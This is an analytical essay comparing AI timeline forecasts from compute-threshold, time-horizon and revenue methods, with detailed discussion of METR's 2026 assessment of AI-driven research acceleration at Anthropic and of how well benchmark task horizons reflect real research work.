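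A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same event made at about the same time. Several forecasts from 2025 and January 2026 estimate when AI will be able to do roughly all cognitive work. The compute-threshold forecasts gave late 2028 (Crox's re-run) and 2034 (GATE). AI Futures Project reported overall medians for top-expert-dominating AI of December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland, who both relied on the horizon trend. The horizon-based dates are on average only about a year later than the compute-threshold dates, while the two dates within each pair are at least four years apart.

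The milestones still don't match exactly. Crox's also covers physical tasks, provided that enough robots exist, which should make its date later than the others, but it is the earliest of the four. By 2025, then, you could no longer tell from a forecaster's method whether the date would be early or late.

The same is true for AI research alone. In Davidson's model, AI automates research one or two years before the rest of the economy, so Crox's inputs imply a date around 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's overall median for SAR was 2031, and Kwa's model put 99% automation in 2032.

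Crox and Kwa disagree mainly about how far AI systems are from full automation, since their growth rates of 12x and 13x a year are nearly equal. Crox's requirement for full automation was 5.3 orders of magnitude above the systems of late 2024. A year of growth would have reduced that to 4.2 by January 2026, compared with 6.3 under Kwa's midpoints. The extra 2.1 orders of magnitude take 1.9 years at 13x a year, which is about half the gap between late 2028 and Kwa's median. Slower compute growth after 2029 and weaker feedback from AI probably explain most of the rest.

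Modelling choices within the horizon-based family have moved dates even further. With Lifland's median inputs, the *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year change:

- About two years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before the milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and a programming error had exaggerated the speedup.
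- About one year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for how the time horizon grows.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from including the computation that experiments need.

The slower growth of measured 80% horizons contributed only 0.6 years. Most of the change came from modelling the same process differently.

The assumed shape of the horizon trend matters just as much. Kokotajlo's model gave 2029 for AC if doublings get easier, and 2034 if they don't. With the recent four-month doubling time, it gave 2030 even without easier doublings. Changing this assumption can therefore move a task-horizon forecast by five years, which is more than the average difference between the two families of forecasts after their milestones and inputs are aligned.

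### How independent the forecasts are

These forecasters share much of their evidence, so agreement on a date would add less credibility than if they had worked separately. Crox took growth rates from Epoch AI, which also built GATE. Kwa's compute projection is consistent with Epoch AI's in the near term and follows the AI Futures Model's after 2030.

An error in the data the two methods share affects them differently. If effective compute has grown more slowly than Epoch AI estimates, a compute-threshold forecast will be too early, but the same error mostly cancels out in a horizon-based forecast. Agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence that the past measurements are accurate. It doesn't rule out a future slowdown, which would push back the dates from both methods.

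Crox's re-run also used evidence from agents to lower the compute requirement. Without that change, Davidson's model gives late 2034 instead of late 2028. The closer match with horizon-based forecasts therefore comes partly from using the same kind of evidence in both methods.

The modellers also borrow from one another. The AI Futures Model follows Davidson in having AI automate part of its own research, and Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took parameter estimates partly from other forecasts. Kwa's result is good evidence that the date doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model's extra complexity, but much weaker evidence for the assumptions the two models share.

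A model's results can influence a forecaster's overall view, so that view is not an independent check on the model either. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the group equates with top-expert-dominating AI) moved to 2032 in December 2024 after early versions of the *AI 2027* model gave earlier dates than he expected. It moved to 2035 in November 2025 after intermediate results from the next model. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because he found one of Lifland and Jurkovic's methods convincing, though he suspected that it seemed convincing because recent events had shaped his intuitions.

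In August 2026, the group's forecasts based on task length, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The measurements differ, but the same people chose the threshold for each and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

Older forecasts are more independent because the forecasters could not have known today's answers. Around 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each compared the brain's computing speed with the growth of computing and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. But the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, then revised his prediction to 2040 in 1999. These early compute-based forecasts include the dates expected today, but they range from 2010 to 2040.

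Revenue is another check that uses neither training compute nor task length. In December 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1x a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. That date falls among the others. However, fast-growing industries have always levelled off well before that point, and it is unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

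### Forecasters who expect later dates

The researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Part of the contrast comes from the milestones, since full automation requires much more than a SAR. Erdil is not especially cautious about the near future, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The main disagreement in the debate was about how soon AI research will feed back into faster progress. In a September 2026 guest post, the technologist Ramez Naam also doubts that this feedback is imminent.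 *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) cites his post as part of the same dispute.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees less with the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that past observations are noisy and that a small difference in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way. He also thinks some people are overreacting to recent evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

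Some forecasters have moved their dates earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, and now expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this partly on AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, and partly on METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. That assessment was also the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's November revision, so Patel's revision does not independently confirm the project's.

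Even forecasters with early medians have reasons to give later dates some weight. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said AI might still lack the ability to learn continuously while it works and the ability to learn from as few examples as people do. He thought AI might automate research without either, but still gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In August 2026 Halstead worried that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back automated coding. Lifland's range that month left a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070.

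A date like Erdil's can result from slow growth in effective compute, even without an unusually high compute requirement. Suppose that full automation needs five orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best systems have. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 1.5x a year, the slow rates in Crox's conservative scenario, effective compute would grow 2.25x a year and reach the requirement in about 2041. If effective compute grew 12x a year, it would get there in the summer of 2031. The later date requires growth to slow sharply and soon, with AI doing little to speed it up. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, which is evidence against that.

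## How far each method moves when AI agents improve

When an agent finishes a longer task than anyone expected, some forecast dates change immediately and others don't, depending on whether the forecaster's model has an input that the result can change.

### Where a test result enters each model

Cotra's biological anchors model has no input for what agents can do, so an agent that finishes a 12-hour task does not directly change any of the model's numbers.

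A forecaster who finds the agent impressive can still reweight the anchors by hand. Suppose they decide that agents this good were three times as likely to appear by now if the lifetime or short-horizon anchor is right as if one of the other anchors is. The combined weight on those two anchors then rises from 25% to 50%. But the threefold ratio is a guess, and nothing in the model helps the forecaster choose it.

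At Cotra's growth rates, the largest training run would reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP in about 2035, so a forecaster who moved all the weight to the short-horizon anchor would bring the date forward by about 15 years.

Cotra lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers had already reached, but this adjustment can only delay the forecast date. Each year without transformative AI rules out more of the low requirements, but agents that fall short of the milestone do not rule out high requirements, however good they are.

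Better agents might also be a sign of faster algorithmic progress, which would bring the date forward. But Cotra estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from an image-recognition test, so a forecaster would have to replace her estimate with one based on agents.

In Davidson's framework, better agents can change the compute requirement itself. An estimate of the share of tasks AI can do today shows how far AI has moved along the framework's curve, and Crox used it this way in 2025. Whether the requirement changes depends on how much compute the improvement took. If AI goes from 1% to 20% of tasks while effective compute grows a hundredfold, the improvement matches Davidson's curve and the requirement stays the same. If the same improvement takes only a tenfold increase, the requirement falls by one OOM, which moves the forecast about 11 months earlier at 13x growth a year.

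In a horizon-based forecast, a new measurement changes both the starting point and the slope of the trend. Forecasters may also revise the threshold horizon after seeing what a model with a given horizon can do.

### Two imagined years

Suppose every method puts the milestone six years away and, to keep the arithmetic simple, AI does not speed up research. Effective compute must grow by six orders of magnitude (OOMs), at one OOM a year. The time horizon must double 18 times, at three doublings a year. AI can do 1% of tasks, and in Davidson's framework it also needs six more OOMs of effective compute to do all of them.

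Now imagine a year in which agents improve sharply while compute stays flat. The horizon doubles six times and AI goes from 1% to 20% of tasks. In a different imagined year, compute grows tenfold and agents do not improve at all. The forecast dates change as follows:

| Forecast | Agents improve, compute flat | Compute grows tenfold, agents stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, same weights | One year later | No change |
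| Davidson's framework, recalibrated | One year earlier | One year later |
| Time horizon, old doubling time | One year earlier | One year later |
| Time horizon, that year's growth rate | Three years earlier | Never |

The AI Futures Model would move in the same direction as the plain horizon trend. If agents improved while compute stayed flat, its users would have to attribute all of the improvement to better software. If compute grew but agents did not improve, they would conclude that each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than they had thought, and would raise their estimate of the compute required.

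Adjusting the forecast to agents' progress is more reasonable in both cases, because the milestone is defined by what AI can do. A forecaster using the biological anchors would still be on schedule if compute grew tenfold without improving agents, and would be behind schedule if compute grew too slowly, even in the year agents improved most.

It is harder to say how far to follow them. Some possible sources of improvement without more compute, such as moving existing compute to reinforcement learning, run out. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that six doublings of the horizon normally take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. Moving the date one year earlier therefore seems safer than moving it three years earlier.

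If agents' scores stay flat for a year, a forecaster should first check whether the test can still detect improvement. METR's older suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so agents could have kept improving without their scores showing it. If the test is sound, pushing the forecast back by one year may not be enough, because the lack of progress is also evidence that agents need something other than more compute.

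### Early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Real surprises are smaller, and compute usually grows as agents improve. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

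That fourfold increase in her forecast is only two doublings, or eight months at a four-month doubling time. The measurement alone justified an even smaller shift. On the seven-month trend, a model released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 should have had a horizon of nearly seven hours. The measured twelve hours is about six months ahead of that, and the bottom of the interval is no higher than Opus 4.5's own horizon.

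Cotra didn't take the figure literally. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, and ported a large game to another platform. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, though they are unusually well specified.

Cotra also began to doubt that long horizons mean much. People can divide a month-long task among several workers, though they can rarely do so with a one-hour task, and a year-long software project may be little more than a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going by passing pieces to one another. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But if it mostly works, the threshold horizon is much shorter than many forecasters assume. If horizons double every four months,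 lowering the threshold from a working year to 80 hours brings the forecast date forward by about a year and a half.

The AI Futures Project's medians for the Automated Coder (AC) moved by about a year and a half that spring, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. AI Futures Project lists four main causes, and not all of them are improvements in AI:

- **A new test suite.** The modellers switched to Time Horizon 1.1, which shows a faster trend for mostly the same models.
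- **New models.** They added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that began in 2024.
- **A shorter doubling time.** They cut their estimate from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), because of the new suite, the new models and a closer analysis of the existing data.
- **A lower threshold.** Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the doubling time mattered most. An 80% horizon of one hour must double 12.6 times to reach three working years, so shortening each doubling by a month and a half brings the forecast forward by 19 months. The lower threshold brings it forward by another six. For Lifland, who had started with a threshold of about 130 years, shortening each of 18 doublings by one month brings the forecast forward by 18 months, close to the change in his median. The full model also includes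 AI speeding up research, so these figures show only the relative size of the causes.

The modellers also looked at evidence from outside METR's tests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But revenue can give a false impression of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI was growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue increases, even if neither company grows faster.

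The group had also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, a preliminary analysis put it at 75%. The group moved its forecast dates earlier because progress, though slower than in the scenario, was faster than it had come to expect by December 2025.

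The opposite had happened in August 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. But he had taken seriously an argument for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The same result can therefore lead two people to move their dates in opposite directions if they expected different things.

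Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were a new way to build AI, and developing them did not require AI to do much of the research.

### November 2026: METR's assessment of Anthropic

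From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined internal benchmark scores and data on computing and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. They also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

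The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the models' scores went from rising about 15 points a year to rising about 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

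A forecaster also needs to know whether Anthropic's models made a single jump or began to improve at a faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models could explain the public models but doesn't fit the unreleased ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63x the earlier rate also matched the points well. A jump brings the date forward by a fixed amount, while growth at 1.63x the earlier rate shortens the remaining time by nearly 40%.

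Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers speed up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the supporting evidence is redacted. Even the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

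Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This supports METR's figure only a little, since both estimates rely on Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

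This news hardly affects a plain horizon-based forecast, because METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months was close to what the AI Futures Project already assumed. A biological-anchors forecast doesn't change unless the forecaster revises the rate of algorithmic progress.

Updating the growth rate in a compute-threshold forecast changes the forecast a great deal, even if the compute requirement stays the same. At Kwa's midpoints, steady effective compute growth of 13x a year leads to 99% automation by autumn 2031. If effective compute grew by twice as many orders of magnitude a year, it would reach that level in late 2028. The 2028 date assumes that the whole field moves at Anthropic's speed and that the speed lasts. It may also count some of the acceleration twice, because Kwa's growth rate was already an estimate for early 2026.

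### How the AI Futures Project filtered its simulations

The AI Futures Project's forecast moved furthest, because its model simulates how much AI speeds up research and METR had now estimated that speedup. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7x the historical rate. The published numbers imply roughly the same result, since AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a total of 1.72x.

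Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November was under 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. In *AI 2027*, this speedup comes five months later.

The modellers kept the model's equations and the parameter ranges they had already chosen, and selected the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's August settings would have reached 1.7x. In the selected futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is February 2027.

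The date is so early partly because of how good AI's research taste is in those futures. In the median one, it already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Yet according to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Both can be true, but the model may overestimate AI's taste in order to explain the speedup.

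Filtering also can't correct a mistake in the equations. If the model leaves out the real cause of the acceleration, filtering keeps the futures in which some other parameter happens to have the same effect, and those futures may be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure and reached no strong conclusion.

The result depends on which facts the simulations must match. When the modellers also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the futures that met both requirements than in most that passed only the November test. METR's uncertainty also matters. If Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3x and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.24x, and many more ordinary futures would pass.

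Besides the filtered model, the forecasters used a simple extrapolation of research taste that assumed no further acceleration, which gave July or September 2027. They also extrapolated how much each additional ECI point adds to the speedup of software research, which gave July or December 2027. All the forecasters came to expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

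### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the reasons:

1. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so algorithms must supply all the extra progress. They have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which she widened to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
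2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about 10x.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People may also overestimate the value of working faster. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said the value of the work had risen only 1.4x to 2x.

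Anthropic's code output suggests a large effect, though a smaller one than the polls do. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the code was of similar quality and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagreed.

A tenfold speedup would have large consequences. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold speedup would be as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Its author thought a speedup that large was very unlikely, but would have expected advanced AI much sooner if it were real.

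### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that a researcher speedup this large is implausible, because even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI models.

These percentages follow from a simple model that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt:

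`software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45`

Making labour seven times as effective multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Cutting experiment compute by 91% divides progress by the same amount. The figure for researchers follows if a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because 49 times as many people would then do seven times as much work.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formulas, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. This probably understates how useful AI is, because GPT-5.2 is already a capable coding model and the answers measure only what the newest models add to it. METR instead compared Anthropic's pace with the period before October 2025. The true figure for OpenAI should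 be higher than 1.3x, though perhaps still far below 7x.

Tadepalli suggests that much of the acceleration could instead come from faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24x faster progress even if AI helped no more than before. Anthropic also had good reason to expand experiment compute, since researchers who test more ideas need more of it.

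Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, not on figures for what it did. The two causes are also hard to separate, since on this account Anthropic bought more experiment compute partly because AI had made its researchers more productive. They still have different implications for a forecast, because AI's help can grow with each new model, while experiment compute can grow only as fast as Anthropic can pay for it and find the chips.

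Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence that AI's help is not yet decisive. DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, although its internal models had presumably been weaker. If better internal models were the main source of progress, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

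Tadepalli's remaining argument concerns a later milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think the difficulty comes afterwards, when AI needs data from other fields. METR's findings don't address that later stage, so they could bring the date of SAR forward without changing how long it takes to get from SAR to the later milestone.

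### Davidson: earlier dates, but not necessarily an explosion

Davidson makes a similar distinction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. That depends on a feedback loop, which he divides into three stages:

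- **More capable AI does more research work.** Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in useful labour.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** Here his view changed only a little. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace, so a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't prevent all acceleration, but it could still limit progress later.
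- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** He thinks this is slightly stronger than before, since some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise their estimate for at least one stage. If they doubt that AI supplied much of the extra labour, they must conclude that each unit of research effort achieved more than expected.

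Tadepalli's explanation is a problem for the second stage. In Davidson's account, labour grew faster than usual while compute did not, and he infers from this that compute has not yet held researchers back. If Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute faster than usual, the past year did not test what happens when only labour growth speeds up, and compute for experiments could limit progress sooner than he expects. Davidson would still expect progress to become two to three times as fast once AI research is automated, even if it did not keep accelerating.

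## Whether success on long benchmark tasks shows that research can be automated

METR's estimate for Anthropic covered progress on well-specified tasks, and the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate come from tasks of the same kind. To get from those tasks to automated research, a forecaster reasons roughly as follows:

1. Agents finish benchmark tasks that take people a long time, and the tasks they can finish keep getting longer.
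2. These tasks resemble the work that AI researchers do.
3. So once the time horizon is long enough, agents can do AI research without people.

Few people dispute that AI models can complete long benchmark tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It is much less certain how closely those tasks resemble research.

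METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a codebase, and other people. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real work and found that agents did worse on its messier ones.

AI companies' training methods add to the problem. One of the original METR paper's main authors points out that companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that software can grade. Models therefore get a lot of practice at work that resembles benchmarks. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on.

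METR (2025) compared automated tests with human review on real software issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, they found none that a project could have accepted without further work. Newer models show a similar contrast. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

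### METR's tests of judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that software can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is close to real AI research, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and whether a test would measure it. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

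In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used the same collection of rated arguments as in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (METR, 2026). No program can check whether such an argument is good, so the model has to judge it.

On tasks with automatic checks, by contrast, the length of task that models can finish was still doubling every 3.6 months. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its score on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

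Models are getting better at designing evaluations, but it is hard to say how fast. Newsroom America reports that Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. In both accounts, models fall short of what METR's staff would use. But METR specialises in evaluations, so a design its staff wouldn't use might still be as good as most researchers would produce. A forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from these two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

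### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, supplies evidence from real research work. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the tasks that its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates by how long the task would take a person:

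| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

We can convert these rates into rough time horizons by placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two points. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months.

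The researchers' choice of tasks could bias this growth rate in either direction. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the period. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would rise even without better models. If they responded to better models by delegating harder work, success rates would understate the improvement. An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

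The September post also reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Counting assisted successes would therefore more than double the total for tasks of that length, compared with counting only unassisted ones. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

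OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' research judgement in interviews. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Agents may therefore have begun to contribute research ideas, but we can't tell how often from a few interviews.

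### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data of this kind discredit the benchmark trend. He used the scores of each company's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate their horizon on METR's tasks, then compared it with the length of real tasks that the models complete inside the company. At 80% reliability, the estimated benchmark horizon was 33 times the real-task horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

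Naam also gives much larger ratios. He estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But these ratios may compare one company's best model with another company's work, so the matched figures of 33 and 41 are fairer.

Even the matched figures are not directly comparable, because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the code. OpenAI estimates how long a person would take, and if it has its own researchers in mind, its estimates will be much shorter for the same work. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Correcting for a difference that large would cut Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to between 2 and 7.

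Impossible tasks also affect the comparison, as critics pointed out to Naam. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, while METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. Suppose 15% of the requests at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the agent reaches 94% only on tasks a quarter as long as those on which it reaches 80%. The impossible requests would therefore make the measured horizon too short by a factor of four.

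The choice of 80% reliability also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the data. The curve through OpenAI's October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same method would give 36 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse. The 50% horizon would only rise from 2.2 hours to 2.4, because it is much closer to the lengths of the tasks in the table.

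A comparison at 50% is therefore safer, and it can use METR's measurements instead of an estimate from ECI. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, which is 18 times the 2.2 hours on OpenAI's internal tasks. This ratio still mixes different ways of counting human time. METR and OpenAI both acknowledge that agents do worse on real work, so the gap is real, but Naam's factor of 33 probably overstates it.

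A forecast may also already allow for the gap between benchmark and real horizons. Kokotajlo's threshold for the Automated Coder in April was a benchmark horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. If real horizons are 33 times shorter, an AI at that threshold could do about 60 hours of real work at a time. A forecaster who chose one year because benchmark tasks are too clean should not lengthen the threshold again in response to Naam.

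### One model, several horizons

Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, explains why one model can have such different horizons. He looked at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. He estimated that by 1 March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, and he thought a ratio well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a ratio of about four.

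Agents do well on these tasks because they can check their own work. An agent writes tests, improves its program until more of them pass, and repeats this for as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision wastes some time, but the tests usually expose it. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality and he sometimes had to tell them to keep going.

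He also estimated that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, his ratios give three horizons for roughly the same models, and three dates for reaching one month if each horizon doubles every 3.6 months:

| Type of task | 50% horizon, early 2026 | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
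| Software that is easy to check and needs no new ideas | About 240 hours | Already reached |
| METR's suite | 12 hours | Spring 2027 |
| Typical tasks inside AI companies | 4 to 6 hours | July to September 2027 |

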